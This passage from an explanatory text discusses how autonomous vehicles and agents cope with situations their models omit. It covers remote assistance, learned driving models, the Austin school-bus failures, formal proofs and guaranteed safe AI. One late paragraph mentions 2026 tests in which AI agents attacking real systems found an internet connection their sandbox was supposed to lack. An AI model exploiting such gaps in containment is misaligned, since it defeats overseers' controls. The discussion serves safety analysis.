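The trade-off between stopping and driving on, worked out earlier for "something else", now depends on the proportion of alarms that are real. Only 4.5% are, so stopping at every alarm is the better policy only if driving on in an excursion would do at least 22 times as much harm as a stop. This is easily true on an empty part of the loop, but perhaps not at the junction with a lorry close behind. Stopping is also dangerous on a railway crossing, just after a bend on a fast road, or in the path of a fire engine, and an aircraft on final approach can't stop at all.

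The designers could therefore mark places on the map where the shuttle must not stop, and have it drive slowly to the nearest safe place instead. That is sensible if the alarm concerns a dirty camera. But if the alarm concerns the map or an object directly ahead, the shuttle would be relying on the part of its model that may be wrong.

Some vehicles can hand control to an occupant. The handover requires someone who is awake, able to drive and sitting at a set of controls, and the shuttle's passengers may be none of these. If a driver who has been reading needs 10 seconds to take over (an assumed figure), a car at 95 km/h must first drive itself for 264 metres through the situation it has just flagged. Even a person whose job is to watch may not be ready, as the crash in Tempe showed. A handover therefore works best for excursions that the car can predict, such as the end of the motorway,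 and the car still needs a stopping manoeuvre in case nobody responds.

### Calling a remote assistant

Driverless taxis have no driver to hand over to, so they call a remote assistant, a person in an office. Koopman argues that robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without these assistants, except in highly constrained conditions. He considers them an essential part of the safety system, though companies tend to present their advice as optional. Remote assistance is safe only if four things go right.

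An assistant can help only if the car detects that it needs help and requests it. Koopman calls this detection a huge technical challenge, because machine-learned software tends to be overconfident in situations it wasn't trained for. All the limits of detection described above apply.

The assistant also has to understand the situation, and a live picture may not be enough. If someone is lying on the road, she needs to know whether the car hit him or he tripped. The car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. So she may have to review what happened before the call while traffic moves around the car.

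The third condition is enough time and control to solve the problem. Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene may take tens of seconds or longer. In 30 seconds the shuttle travels 167 metres at 20 km/h, so it normally has to stop before it requests help. Remote assistance therefore does not replace a safe stop. The assistant may also be unable to act, for example because company policy forbids her to move the car remotely.

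Finally, assistants make mistakes that the car can't correct. If the software can't determine whether a light is red and the assistant wrongly answers that it is green, the software has nothing to check her answer against. Koopman recommends training, qualification and monitoring to keep such errors rare. False alarms make them harder to prevent. In the shuttle example, an assistant would deal with about 21 false alarms for every real one, and might get used to pressing "continue". If she wrongly dismissed 5% of the real alarms (an invented figure), unhandled excursions would almost double, from 1 to 1.95 in 40,000 scenes.

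These conditions are harder to meet when many cars request help at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. The invented fleet of 1,000 cars has one car waiting on an average day and 200 during a power cut. If the company has 10 assistants who each need two minutes per call, the last of the 200 cars would wait 38 minutes before anyone looked at its problem. To start every call within two minutes, the company would need 100 assistants. Real calls would probably take longer during an emergency because the streets would be more chaotic.

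Koopman wants companies to plan for such surges, including those caused by hurricanes and earthquakes, which they haven't yet experienced. An assistant could answer a question such as how to treat a dark traffic light just once, and the answer would go to every car in the area. That would shorten the queue, but a wrong answer would reach 200 cars. A power cut or an earthquake may also disable the mobile network, so cars need a fallback that doesn't depend on placing a call.

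## Do large learned models make closure unnecessary?

The designers of the campus shuttle wrote their model by hand, and monitors, fallbacks and remote assistants handle whatever they left out. Many developers hope to avoid much of this work by training large neural networks on very broad data. Such a network doesn't need a fixed list of objects. It can name things its designers never thought of and may be able to reason about them, so perhaps nobody needs to write the list.

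Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that he thinks trying to collect every unusual situation fails because new ones keep turning up. A 16-year-old who has just finished driving lessons has seen very few of them, but she can reason through the rest. Olson expects a machine that understands how people behave to need far less data than one that memorises. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles* reports a similar argument from the chip company NVIDIA, which says that rare cases require models that can reason about cause and effect.

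The argument addresses the heavy tail. If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, nobody can fix them one at a time, but one general skill might help with thousands. The comparison with the teenager is a little generous, though, because she has also spent 16 years watching how people and objects move, and new drivers still crash much more often than experienced ones.

### Naming a scooter without a list

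An ordinary image classifier has one output for each kind of object, so the shuttle's would have five. An open-vocabulary system learns from pictures with captions instead. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million such pairs. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers *u*, and another turns a phrase into a list *v* of the same length. Training makes the score

(u · v) / (|u| |v|)

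high for a picture and its own caption and low for a picture and somebody else's. To identify an object, the system scores its picture against a set of phrases and picks the highest.

The shuttle's designers could then add scooters by typing "person on an electric scooter". They wouldn't have to retrain the network if its training captions covered scooters or something similar. But somebody still has to supply the phrases, and one of them will score highest even if none fits. If nobody types the scooter phrase, the network may still label the rider a pedestrian.

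Newer models can write their own descriptions, so they don't need a list of phrases. The planning software then needs a rule for "man standing on a small wheeled board". End-to-end driving avoids that step by training one network to turn sensor data into a path for the car, without a list of object types in between. This would have removed one of the faults in the Tempe crash, where Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it changed her label. Such a network might still have failed to respond to her for some other reason.

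### Driving with reasons attached

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models add language to end-to-end driving. The largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, takes in video from up to seven cameras, the car's recent motion and optional text. One part of the network, with 32 billion parameters, interprets the scene and writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why. A smaller part turns the larger part's internal representation into a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* describes these models as teachers that run in data centres. Developers use them to train smaller networks for cars, and NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with such networks in late 2026 or early 2027.

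NVIDIA's best evidence that reasoning helps comes from the first model in the family, which had 35% fewer close encounters in simulation than a version that produced only a path. The latest model's gains are harder to see in the company's published scores.

| Test | Alpamayo 1.5 Nano (10 billion parameters) | Alpamayo 2 Super (34 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the recorded path (lower is better) | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
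| Reasoning about unfamiliar scenes | 0.414 | 0.433 |
| Driving in simulation | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

The difference in the first row is half a centimetre. That test also lets the model propose six paths and counts only the one closest to what the recorded car did, whereas a real car must commit to one. It is an open-loop test, so the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the model does. The simulation is closed-loop, so each action changes what happens next, but the ranges of the two scores overlap. On the reasoning test, NVIDIA, which ran the comparisons itself, lists a score of 0.502 for GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. This gives some support to the idea that broad training helps with unfamiliar scenes, although the test measures the quality of the reasoning, not the driving.

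The written explanations may help engineers find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of path. But the model produces the path from its internal representation, not from the text, so the explanation and the path may not match. NVIDIA used further training to make them more consistent, and reports a 37% improvement in the first model. An engineer who reads "slow down for the cyclist" still has to check whether the cyclist affected the path.

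### Elephants on request

Learned models can also simulate events that are rare in real driving. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next in a scene, given what the car does. Waymo (2026) adapted one from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo's model generates both camera images and lidar data, which are distance measurements from the car's lasers.

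Engineers can control the simulation by changing how the car drives, rearranging the road and other road users, or typing a description. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex and a flooded suburban street with floating furniture. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed in the same place.

A world model helps when new software drives differently from the car that made a recording, because the recording then lacks the views the software would need. Older methods that reconstruct a scene from its images fail when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. The world model fills in the missing views, so engineers can ask what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of giving way.

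It is less clear how far anyone can rely on the answer. Waymo calls the simulations hyper-realistic but gives no measurements of how closely they match real sensor data, or how well a failure in simulation predicts one on the road. Generated scenes contain no information about how often an event occurs, so they can't reduce the estimate of missing mass. If the simulator and the driving software contain the same error about how a cyclist moves, the software will pass the simulated test despite that error.

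Somebody also has to think of the elephant, or at least write a program that requests unusual scenes. Somebody then has to decide what the car should do and check that it does it, which may be harder than generating the scene. Waymo published its simulated flooded street in February 2026, and in April one of its cars detected floodwater and drove into it. Waymo doesn't say whether it had trained or tested the car on such scenes, so the incident doesn't show that the simulator failed.

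### The school buses of Austin

Unlike an elephant, a stopped school bus would be on any list of road hazards in an American city. Texas drivers must stop when its red lights flash and its stop arms are out. But cameras on buses in Austin recorded Waymo cars driving past stopped buses, in one case while a student was crossing.

Waymo said it had updated its software by 17 November 2025, and it announced a recall in December. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that the company also met the school district in December to review the collection of data on light patterns and other conditions. A company could hardly expect a better chance to correct a learned system, because the fault was known, the situation was common and the owner of the buses was willing to help. The training effort still failed, according to the press report that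 Koopman cites.

The cars kept passing school buses after the update. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports about two dozen incidents in Austin by late January, at least four of them after the update. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports a further case on 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had been adequate and said that most of the incidents came after the update. The January figures don't show that, so either many more followed or NHTSA was counting a wider set. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. That may mean a later fix worked, although schools were closed for part of the period.

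Koopman's guess that end-to-end training makes such faults hard to correct is plausible. In a conventional program, an engineer can find the rule for school buses, change it and test the new version. In a large network, the behaviour depends on many parameters, and the engineer can change it only indirectly, by adding training examples. She may not know which examples will work or what else they will change.

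At least one case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus on 12 January. Its software sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Because the software correctly requested help and the error was the assistant's, better training of the network might have made no difference.

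Waymo also maintains that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin district had recorded human drivers breaking the rule more than 10,000 times a year, but they also meet far more buses than Waymo's cars do, so a fair comparison requires the number of violations per encounter. Even if Waymo's rate were lower, it would still be difficult to correct a known fault.

### Repairing a model on the road

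The models described so far do most of their learning before anyone uses them. In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Pat Langley (2019) proposes that a machine should also revise its knowledge while it works. He imagines an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters that enters a region with strong currents, unfamiliar kelp and a volcanic vent that damages its batteries. The vehicle must work out, from little experience, when its surroundings changed and which parts of its knowledge to revise.

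Langley divides the job among four components. A performance element carries out the task, a monitoring element compares observations with expectations, a diagnostic element looks for the cause of any mismatch, and a repair element changes the part of the model responsible. The shuttle's brakes show how this might work. Stopping from 20 km/h within 5 metres implies a deceleration of about 3.1 metres per second squared. If the shuttle takes 8 metres, the deceleration is only about 1.9. Worn brakes would lengthen every stop, while spilled sand would lengthen only those in one place, so a second stop elsewhere helps to distinguish them. If that stop is also long, the repair element replaces 3.1 with 1.9, and the shuttle starts braking earlier.

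The repair is easy because the designers gave the shuttle a number it can change. Handling a scooter is harder because the shuttle would have to invent a new category and learn how its members move. In *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, Langley (2022) accepts that a learner can't search through every possible model, and calls it unrealistic to think that open-world learning must be unconstrained. He would limit the search to revisions of a few types of knowledge, such as categories of objects, maps, skills and natural processes. This allows far more new models than a list of five road users does, but people still choose the limits beforehand.

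In 2019 Langley wrote that researchers had studied each ability separately but hadn't combined them in a single system. Several SAIL-ON teams have since built agents that detect and repair faults in their models, mostly in games. *Towards building Autonomous AI Agents and Robots for Open World Environments* (Goel, 2024) describes another approach. A planner works out a series of steps, and if a novelty makes one of them fail, the agent learns by trial and error how to get past it and stores the new skill for later plans. This was several orders of magnitude more efficient than the existing methods Goel compared it with, but his systems were limited to grid worlds and simulated games. He also assumed that each action has a predictable result, which is seldom true for a robot on a street.

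A general-purpose model might be able to adapt without separate components for diagnosis and repair. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this with small interactive games, all of which people can solve. The player receives no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal.

If a model can solve such games in few moves, that is evidence against the view that large learned models can only repeat what they have seen. It also weakens Langley's argument that mainstream machine learning is ill suited to sudden change because it needs too many examples. However, the games are very small worlds, with a grid of coloured squares and a handful of possible actions. A wrong guess wastes a few moves, and the rules don't change while the player learns them. But the shuttle can't experiment on scooter riders to find out how they react.

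Learning on the road also means that the shuttle drives with a repaired model nobody has tested, a problem that a fixed network doesn't have. Langley even argues that an agent might have to revise its own motives, as an injured runner might take up golf. The designers of a vehicle that drives near a school would probably want to rule that out. They could reasonably let the shuttle make some repairs alone, such as assuming weaker brakes, but require an engineer's approval before it assumed stronger ones.

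### What stays fixed

If the designers replaced their hand-built model with a large network, they would still have to choose its training data. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 2 Super on about 115,000 hours of driving video, or about 3.5 million miles at an assumed average of 30 mph. At the rate in Koopman's example, one dangerous surprise every million miles, the video would contain three or four such surprises. Companies can do better by selecting unusual recordings, and the network also benefits from its earlier training on other material. But somebody has to decide which recordings to keep. Tech Brew reports that Laura Major, who runs the robotaxi company Motional, said at the CES trade show in 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful. Motional uses another learned system to find that data.

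The sensors are fixed too. Alpamayo's inputs include no sound, so a siren can't alert it to a fire engine that is out of view. Its memory is also short. The earlier Alpamayo models receive four images from each camera, covering 0.4 seconds. They would therefore lose a police officer's signal to wait if a lorry hid her for longer than that, unless the designers had anticipated such signals and made another part of the software store them.

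The network can output only the actions its designers provide. Alpamayo builds every path from changes in speed and curvature, which is sensible because a car can follow such a path. But a human driver might also sound the horn, wave someone across or get out and move a branch. A network limited to paths may describe the branch accurately and still have no useful action available.

Test suites are smaller than the training data. NVIDIA's simulation score comes from 913 reconstructed scenes of about 20 seconds each, or roughly five hours of driving. The scenes are harder than average, so they test a model more than five hours on an ordinary road would. But even if a model passed all 913, and they were a fair sample of hard scenes, testers could claim with 95% confidence only that it fails fewer than about 1 in 300 such scenes.

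Finally, operators still write down where and when a car may drive. Waymo classes its system as Level 4, which the NTSB explains as driving without human intervention but only within restricted areas or conditions. Large models may widen those conditions, for example by letting cars drive in fog. That would be a real gain, but the models haven't removed the need to state the conditions.

### Written and unwritten boundaries

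A learned system therefore has a boundary, but much of it is implicit. What a network can handle depends on its training, and nobody can read this from its parameters, so omissions are harder to find. Anyone at the university can see that scooters are missing from the designers' table. To find out whether a network can handle scooters, they would have to test it on many riders in different light, clothing and traffic, and they would still have tested only the cases they thought of.

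But a boundary can be easy to inspect and still be wrong. The shuttle's table was easy to read, but it had no category for scooters when they arrived. Waymo's weather limits were explicit, but its cars still encountered flooded streets. People also write such lists in human categories, while a network may respond to something else, which causes the difficulties that Ryan and McDermid describe. A large network with no written rule about scooters could easily treat their riders more safely than software that forces them into one of five categories.

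This is a good reason to use the network, but it doesn't make the written boundary redundant, because the two have different uses. When the California DMV wanted Waymo's cars off the freeways, it could name the roads, and anyone could see whether the company complied. A regulator can't order a car to avoid scenes that its network handles badly, because neither the regulator nor the company can say in advance which ones those are. An error in a written list is also easier to correct. Once somebody reports the scooters, the university can add them to the table in a minute and suspend the shuttle while they are on the loop. In Austin, a year passed between the first federal inquiry and the inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

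The designers could let a large network handle recognition and driving, and keep the table for deciding when the shuttle runs and what to test. They could also use a general-purpose model to describe every road user it can find in a month of the shuttle's video. If "electric scooter" appears forty times in the descriptions but not in the table, they have found the omission without having to think of scooters first.

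## Can a proof of safety rest on a closed model?

Testing a network on scooter riders covers only the riders tested, whereas a proof can cover every case in a model. For instance, engineers who prove that no path in a finite abstraction leads to a collision don't have to simulate each path. But the model may leave out scooter riders, in which case the proof doesn't cover them.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, examined this limit in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a talk on accidental nuclear war. He asked whether people could worry less if every program in a missile warning system had been proven correct. He answered no, and his main example was a 1960 false alarm in which a US warning system mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack.

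### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the new American warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported what looked like a large Soviet missile attack. In Smith's account, people at an informal conference doubted the warning because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Nobody launched a counter-attack. The radar had detected the rising moon, a possibility its designers had not foreseen.

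Smith relied on newspaper reports, but a declassified Air Force history, Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, confirms the core of the story. According to Ray, the moon set off alarm level five, then the highest, at NORAD, the North American air defence command. The radar sent out two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. The moon entered the lower beam and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. The computer would have predicted where a real missile would land. It made no such prediction, so the staff treated the alarm as false. A 1975 study for the Defense Department, *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, also mentions the missing predictions and adds that the command in charge of the bombers treated the alarm as false too.

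The danger was therefore probably smaller than Smith's account suggests, because the staff had technical evidence as well as common sense. The radar had been in service for only a few days, and the Air Force did not declare it ready for automatic operation until January 1961. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives a more dramatic version in which the warning came with 99.9% certainty, but notes that accounts differ on whether the people in charge stayed calm. Ray mentions neither that figure nor any panic. *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (National Security Archive, 2012) also reports that the warning was quickly recognized as false.

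According to Ray, the Air Force's 1957 requirement called for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The moon may have seemed irrelevant because it is nearly a quarter of a million miles away and the radar's estimated range was 2,500 nautical miles. An echo from that range takes about 0.03 seconds to return, while one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. The equipment presumably matched the late echo with a more recent pulse, which made the moon seem much closer.

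DDR&E (1961), the Pentagon's research directorate, wrote that radar echoes from the moon had been considered remarkable only a few years earlier but were now numerous and powerful. More powerful transmitters had made the moon relevant to the radar, much as a thermal camera would make warm objects relevant to the campus shuttle.

Engineers then kept moon echoes out of the computer. The next false alarms came from electrical interference, which investigators traced to vehicles near the antennas and to test equipment. After that, satellites and their fragments set off alarms until another modification in July 1961. In nine months, the Air Force had found three sources of false alarms that were not in its original requirement.

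### What a proof compares

Smith drew the computer, the model and the world as three boxes in a row. Before writing a program, people form a model of the problem, such as a traffic model in which every vehicle contains enough metal to trigger a detector under the road. This model is wrong about bicycles, which may not trigger the detector. People then write a specification, which states what the program should do, and the program, which states how to do it. A proof of correctness shows that any machine that follows the program will satisfy the specification.

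The program and its specification are both written in the terms of the model, so a proof that they agree can't show whether the model fits the world. Smith wanted computer scientists to call what such a proof shows "relative consistency" instead of correctness. If the warning system's model had contained only missiles, meteors and atmospheric effects, its program could have met the specification and still reported the moon as a missile. A simulation has the same limit because it also runs on a model.

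A specification can also fail to express what its writers want. Smith imagines a program that has to split a number into two factors. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which is correct but useless. The writers forbid the number 1, and the program returns −1 and −14. Smith accepts that trying to construct a proof is valuable because it often reveals slips like these.

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, objected that Smith's claim was too broad, because a program that does arithmetic is about mathematics, and no doubtful model comes between the program and its subject. Ladkin also denied that a description must distort its subject by leaving things out. His statement that his jacket is red, for example, is true whether or not he mentions its size.

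Ladkin is right about the jacket, but only because listeners take his description as open and don't conclude that the jacket has no pockets. Closing a description adds that kind of conclusion, because whatever the description omits is then taken to be absent. Ladkin himself accepts that nobody may be able to establish precisely whether a missile warning system does what its users intend.

Ladkin's more useful suggestion is to prove conditional statements. A team can't prove that a pilot will follow the manual, but it can prove that if she does, the aircraft will behave in a certain way. It can also prove that either the hardware has failed or the program does its job, so if the program doesn't do its job, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer. Ladkin found no similar way to protect a system from wrong requirements.

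### What the proof leaves over

Engineers apply the same idea to a system's surroundings in assume-guarantee reasoning. They write an environment assumption A and prove that the system is safe whenever A holds. They can also divide the work, because one component's guarantee can serve as another's assumption. The shuttle's camera team might guarantee positions accurate to half a metre, and the braking team would then assume that accuracy in its proof.

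The value of such a proof depends on how often A holds. Since A either holds or doesn't, the total probability of harm is

P(harm) = P(harm and A) + P(harm and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, this equals

P(harm) = P(harm | A)P(A) + P(harm | not A)P(not A)

A flawless proof reduces P(harm | A) to zero, so the first term disappears. The second term remains, because the proof doesn't show how often A fails or what the system does when A fails. If the designers know nothing about the system's behaviour outside A, they have to assume that any failure of A could cause harm, and the most they can claim is that P(harm) is at most P(not A).

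Suppose, with invented numbers, that A fails in 1 of every 2,000 scenes on the campus loop, and that 1% of those failures lead to harm. This contributes 5 harmful scenes per million. Suppose also that, without a proof, the shuttle causes harm in 1 per million of the scenes where A holds. The total is then about 6 per million. A perfect proof would reduce it to 5, while halving the number of scenes in which A fails would reduce it to about 3.5. The proof would reduce harm more than the halving if, without it, the shuttle's software caused harm much more often in scenes where A holds.

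A stronger assumption makes the proof easier but holds less often. If A states that nobody ever comes within 20 metres of the shuttle, the proof is short, but A is false for most of the day. In the extreme case, assuming that nobody will be hurt makes the proof trivial. A useful assumption has to support the proof and still hold nearly all the time. It also helps if the machine can check whether the assumption still holds.

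### Working backwards from the machine

In 2019 Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed introspective environment modelling, a way to find such assumptions. The method examines the system itself to find an assumption about its surroundings that is sufficient for safety and that the system's sensors can monitor while it runs.

For small models, the algorithm treats the task as a game between a controller and its environment. It searches for a controller that meets the requirements whatever the environment does. If there isn't one, it finds a counter-strategy, a plan by which the environment can always force a failure. It then looks for a small set of moves that the counter-strategy depends on. Each becomes an assumption of the form "in situation *a*, event *b* does not happen next". The algorithm adds these assumptions and searches again until it finds a controller. On the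 road, a monitor watches for *a* so the system can respond before *b* happens.

The method builds on a 2014 paper by Li, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, in which an automated car must keep another car in view on a road divided into squares. A third car may come between them and block the view, so no controller can guarantee success. The algorithm finds the moves that would make the controller fail, and the car asks its driver to take over when one of them becomes possible.

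The shuttle's designers could work backwards in a similar way. They can't guarantee safety if somebody may step out 3 metres ahead of a shuttle that needs 5 metres to stop. If they assume that nobody will do this, the shuttle would detect a violation too late to stop, so they need an earlier sign. If the shuttle brakes evenly from 20 km/h, it stops in 1.8 seconds, and a person walking at 2 metres per second covers 3.6 metres in that time. So the shuttle can monitor whether anyone is within 3.6 metres of its path, and slow down if someone is. At 10 km/h, the distance is only 1.8 metres.

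This rule doesn't depend on the kind of road user, so it covers a slow scooter rider without mentioning scooters. But it relies on the assumption that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, which is false for runners. The shuttle can measure how fast somebody is moving, but it can't detect whether a person standing still is about to run, or measure the distance to a person hidden by a van.

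The algorithm has a related limit, because it can rule out only moves that the game contains. If the designers gave the shuttle a single braking rate, the algorithm could never derive the assumption that there is no sand on the road. It finds what a system needs from its modelled surroundings, and the designers still have to look for what they left out of the model.

### A range instead of an image

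An assumption about pedestrians is useful only if the neural network that processes the shuttle's camera images detects them accurately. Proving that it does is hard because nobody can define a pedestrian, or even a road lane, in terms of pixels. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by replacing the network in the proof with a simpler description of its output.

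One of their two systems keeps a car in its lane. A network looks at the camera image and estimates how far the car is from the centre of the lane and how much its heading differs from the lane's direction. A short program then chooses the steering angle. If *x* is the car's state and *e* stands for conditions such as lighting, then at each step

next state = f(x, g(h(s(x, e))))

where *s* produces the image, *h* is the network, *g* is the steering program and *f* describes how the car moves. Engineers can analyse *f* and *g*, but *s* and *h* are the difficult part. Hsieh and colleagues replace both with an abstraction M, which gives a set of possible estimates for each state instead of a single one.

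They use data to choose the set's centre and the safety requirement to choose its size. To find the centre, they run the network on many simulated images and fit simple linear formulas that relate its average estimate to the true value. They then analyse the steering program to find which estimates would make it act unsafely, and choose the largest set around the centre that excludes those estimates. A standard program-checking tool confirms that the car is safe as long as every estimate comes from M.

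Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car is 0.5 metres left of centre and the network's average estimate is 0.45. If any estimate from 0.1 to 0.9 leads to safe steering, the largest safe range centred on 0.45 runs from 0.1 to 0.8. An estimate of 0.85 would also be safe, but it lies outside that range, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Hsieh and colleagues call this a safe abstraction. They also want it to be intelligible, so that an auditor can read the formulas, and precise, meaning close to what the real network does. They measure precision by how well the network's estimates match the abstraction. The match was over 90% in some conditions, with finer divisions of the state space, a narrower range of surroundings and a different form of the safety requirement. In other parts of the state space, the network did not match the abstraction very accurately.

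In the two-term formula, A is now the statement that the network's estimates stay within M, and the match is evidence about how often A holds. A figure of 90% would be low for a system that makes many estimates a second. If each estimate independently had a 90% chance of being in range, ten in a row would all be in range only 35% of the time. The proof no longer applies when an estimate falls outside M, though the car may still stay in its lane if the next estimate corrects the error before it does harm.

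The percentage also comes from images simulated under conditions that the researchers chose, so it can't include the effect of a kind of light or road surface that the simulator lacks. Hsieh and colleagues suggest using poor matches to decide where a network needs more work and where to set the limits of its operational design domain. That is probably the best use of the method, because an engineer can act on known weak spots even if the overall percentage is uncertain.

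### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Seshia, proposed extending this approach to very capable AI systems. Their framework, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. The guarantee is explicitly relative to the world model, so its value depends heavily on the model's quality, and Smith's question about how the model relates to the world still applies.

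Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. The shuttle examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | World model | What this might mean for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None stated; assumptions are implicit in the training | A driving network trained on recordings |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | A network that generates street scenes |
| 2 | A learned system that proposes cause-and-effect models, which people test against their own | A program whose proposals include the engineers' model of braking |
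| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | A traffic model that specialists have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models formally proven to be sound abstractions of physical laws | A model of braking derived from mechanics |
| 5 | No particular model; the guarantee covers every possible world | Perhaps a proof about a calculation, but not about a street |

A higher level gives people better reasons to trust the model, but the model may still leave out something they care about. An audit at level 3 can miss whatever the experts have overlooked, and even a level 4 braking model needs the amount of sand on the road as an input.

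Critics doubt that anyone can build the models needed for the most important risks. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols, and that our models of the physical world are far from good enough to turn such proofs into strong guarantees about it. To prove that a DNA-synthesis machine can never produce anything dangerous, for example, engineers would need a model of which molecules harm people and how. Proving that an AI system's advice won't damage a society would require a model of how people respond to it, and nobody is close to having one.

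Defenders reply that a model doesn't have to predict behaviour if it can bound it. The shuttle's designers could assume only that a person may move in any direction at up to 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top speed of the fastest sprinters. This holds for practically everyone on foot, and also for a scooter rider at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), whom the designers never listed. A conservative bound can therefore cover unlisted things, which answers part of the objection.

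But the bound limits the shuttle to about 1.8 km/h when someone is 2 metres from its path, because it would have to be able to stop in 0.16 seconds. The designers could loosen the bound by assuming that people standing still rarely break into a sprint, but then they would need evidence about how people behave, and the critics' objection would apply again. The method works best where physics supplies a tight limit. No comparable limit is known for the effects of a persuasive message or a new molecule, so a conservative model in those areas might have to prohibit nearly everything.

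The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its original plan was to use advanced AI to help people build models and proofs for particular tasks, such as balancing an electricity grid. A grid is a sensible place to start because its components are known and physical laws limit what they can do.

### Contracts for a care robot

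In their May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues apply assume-guarantee contracts to agents that use a language model to plan and act. They argue that no single safety filter is enough, because the information it would need becomes available at different times. Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 3 p.m., check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

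The user layer checks the robot's plan before the robot looks at its surroundings. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The operational layer then uses sensor data to decide whether the robot is certified to act in the current situation. It blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. The functional layer controls the robot's movements as it drives. Each layer's guarantee provides the assumption for the next.

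The guarantees are probabilities. The chance that all three hold is the chance that the user layer's holds, times the chance that the operational layer's holds given that, times the chance that the functional layer's holds given both. If engineers know only the three separate probabilities, they can still use a lower bound:

P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

With 99% for each layer, the result is at least 97%, but with 60% for each, the formula gives −20%, which guarantees nothing.

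Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark of 16 agents in which none scored above 60% for safety. The agents averaged 68.4% for the safety of what they wrote but only 30.4% for what they did. Bensalem and colleagues rightly say that these results are consistent with their argument but don't prove it, since weak filters could produce the same pattern. Their claim that three layers are necessary is also less striking than it sounds, because they would count a single filter that did all three checks at the right times as three layers. Their observation about timing is still useful, since nobody can verify from the caregiver's words whether the corridor is lit.

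Bensalem and colleagues accept that designers can't enumerate the possible failures of such an agent. Their contracts don't require it, because the operational layer starts from a certified set of acceptable situations and blocks everything else, like the restrictive default for an ODD. But designers would have to list the conditions that define this set in a form a computer can check. The paper names five groups of conditions: the physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, the context (such as the time of day), who has authority, and social norms such as privacy. Much of this is feasible in a care home, which has a fixed number of rooms and a timetable, but a norm like "do not intrude on a grieving family" is harder to turn into a condition.

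The permitted actions would also have to be enumerable, and they nearly are for a robot that can drive, speak and carry water. A software agent may also have a short list of tools, but if one of them can run any command on a computer, the agent can take an endless variety of actions. The caregiver's wishes and the home's rules would also have to be written in a form that can be checked, and Bensalem and colleagues describe automatic translation of informal instructions as an open problem. Another open problem is how to estimate the probabilities from records of an agent's behaviour in which one event influences the next.

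Even a complete list of conditions is useful only if each condition is checked reliably. In the 2026 tests where AI agents attacked real systems, the condition that failed was "no connection to the internet", which is easy to state clearly in a contract. A program that relied on the test's written description to check this condition would have approved the test. Trying to contact an outside address could have revealed the connection before the agents found it.

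## By what criteria is a closure judged acceptable?

Even a closed model with proofs, monitors and good test data leaves some risk. Engineers call the risk that remains after all planned measures "residual risk", and it includes the risk from situations that nobody listed. Before the campus shuttle carries its first passenger, somebody has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. Standards and laws give much guidance on how to argue for such a decision, but they seldom set a numerical limit that would decide it.

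### Known and unknown hazards

Carmakers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces this definition to ISO 26262, a standard on malfunctions in road vehicles. Under that standard, a risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable according to "valid societal moral concepts", but the definition does not specify whose judgement counts.

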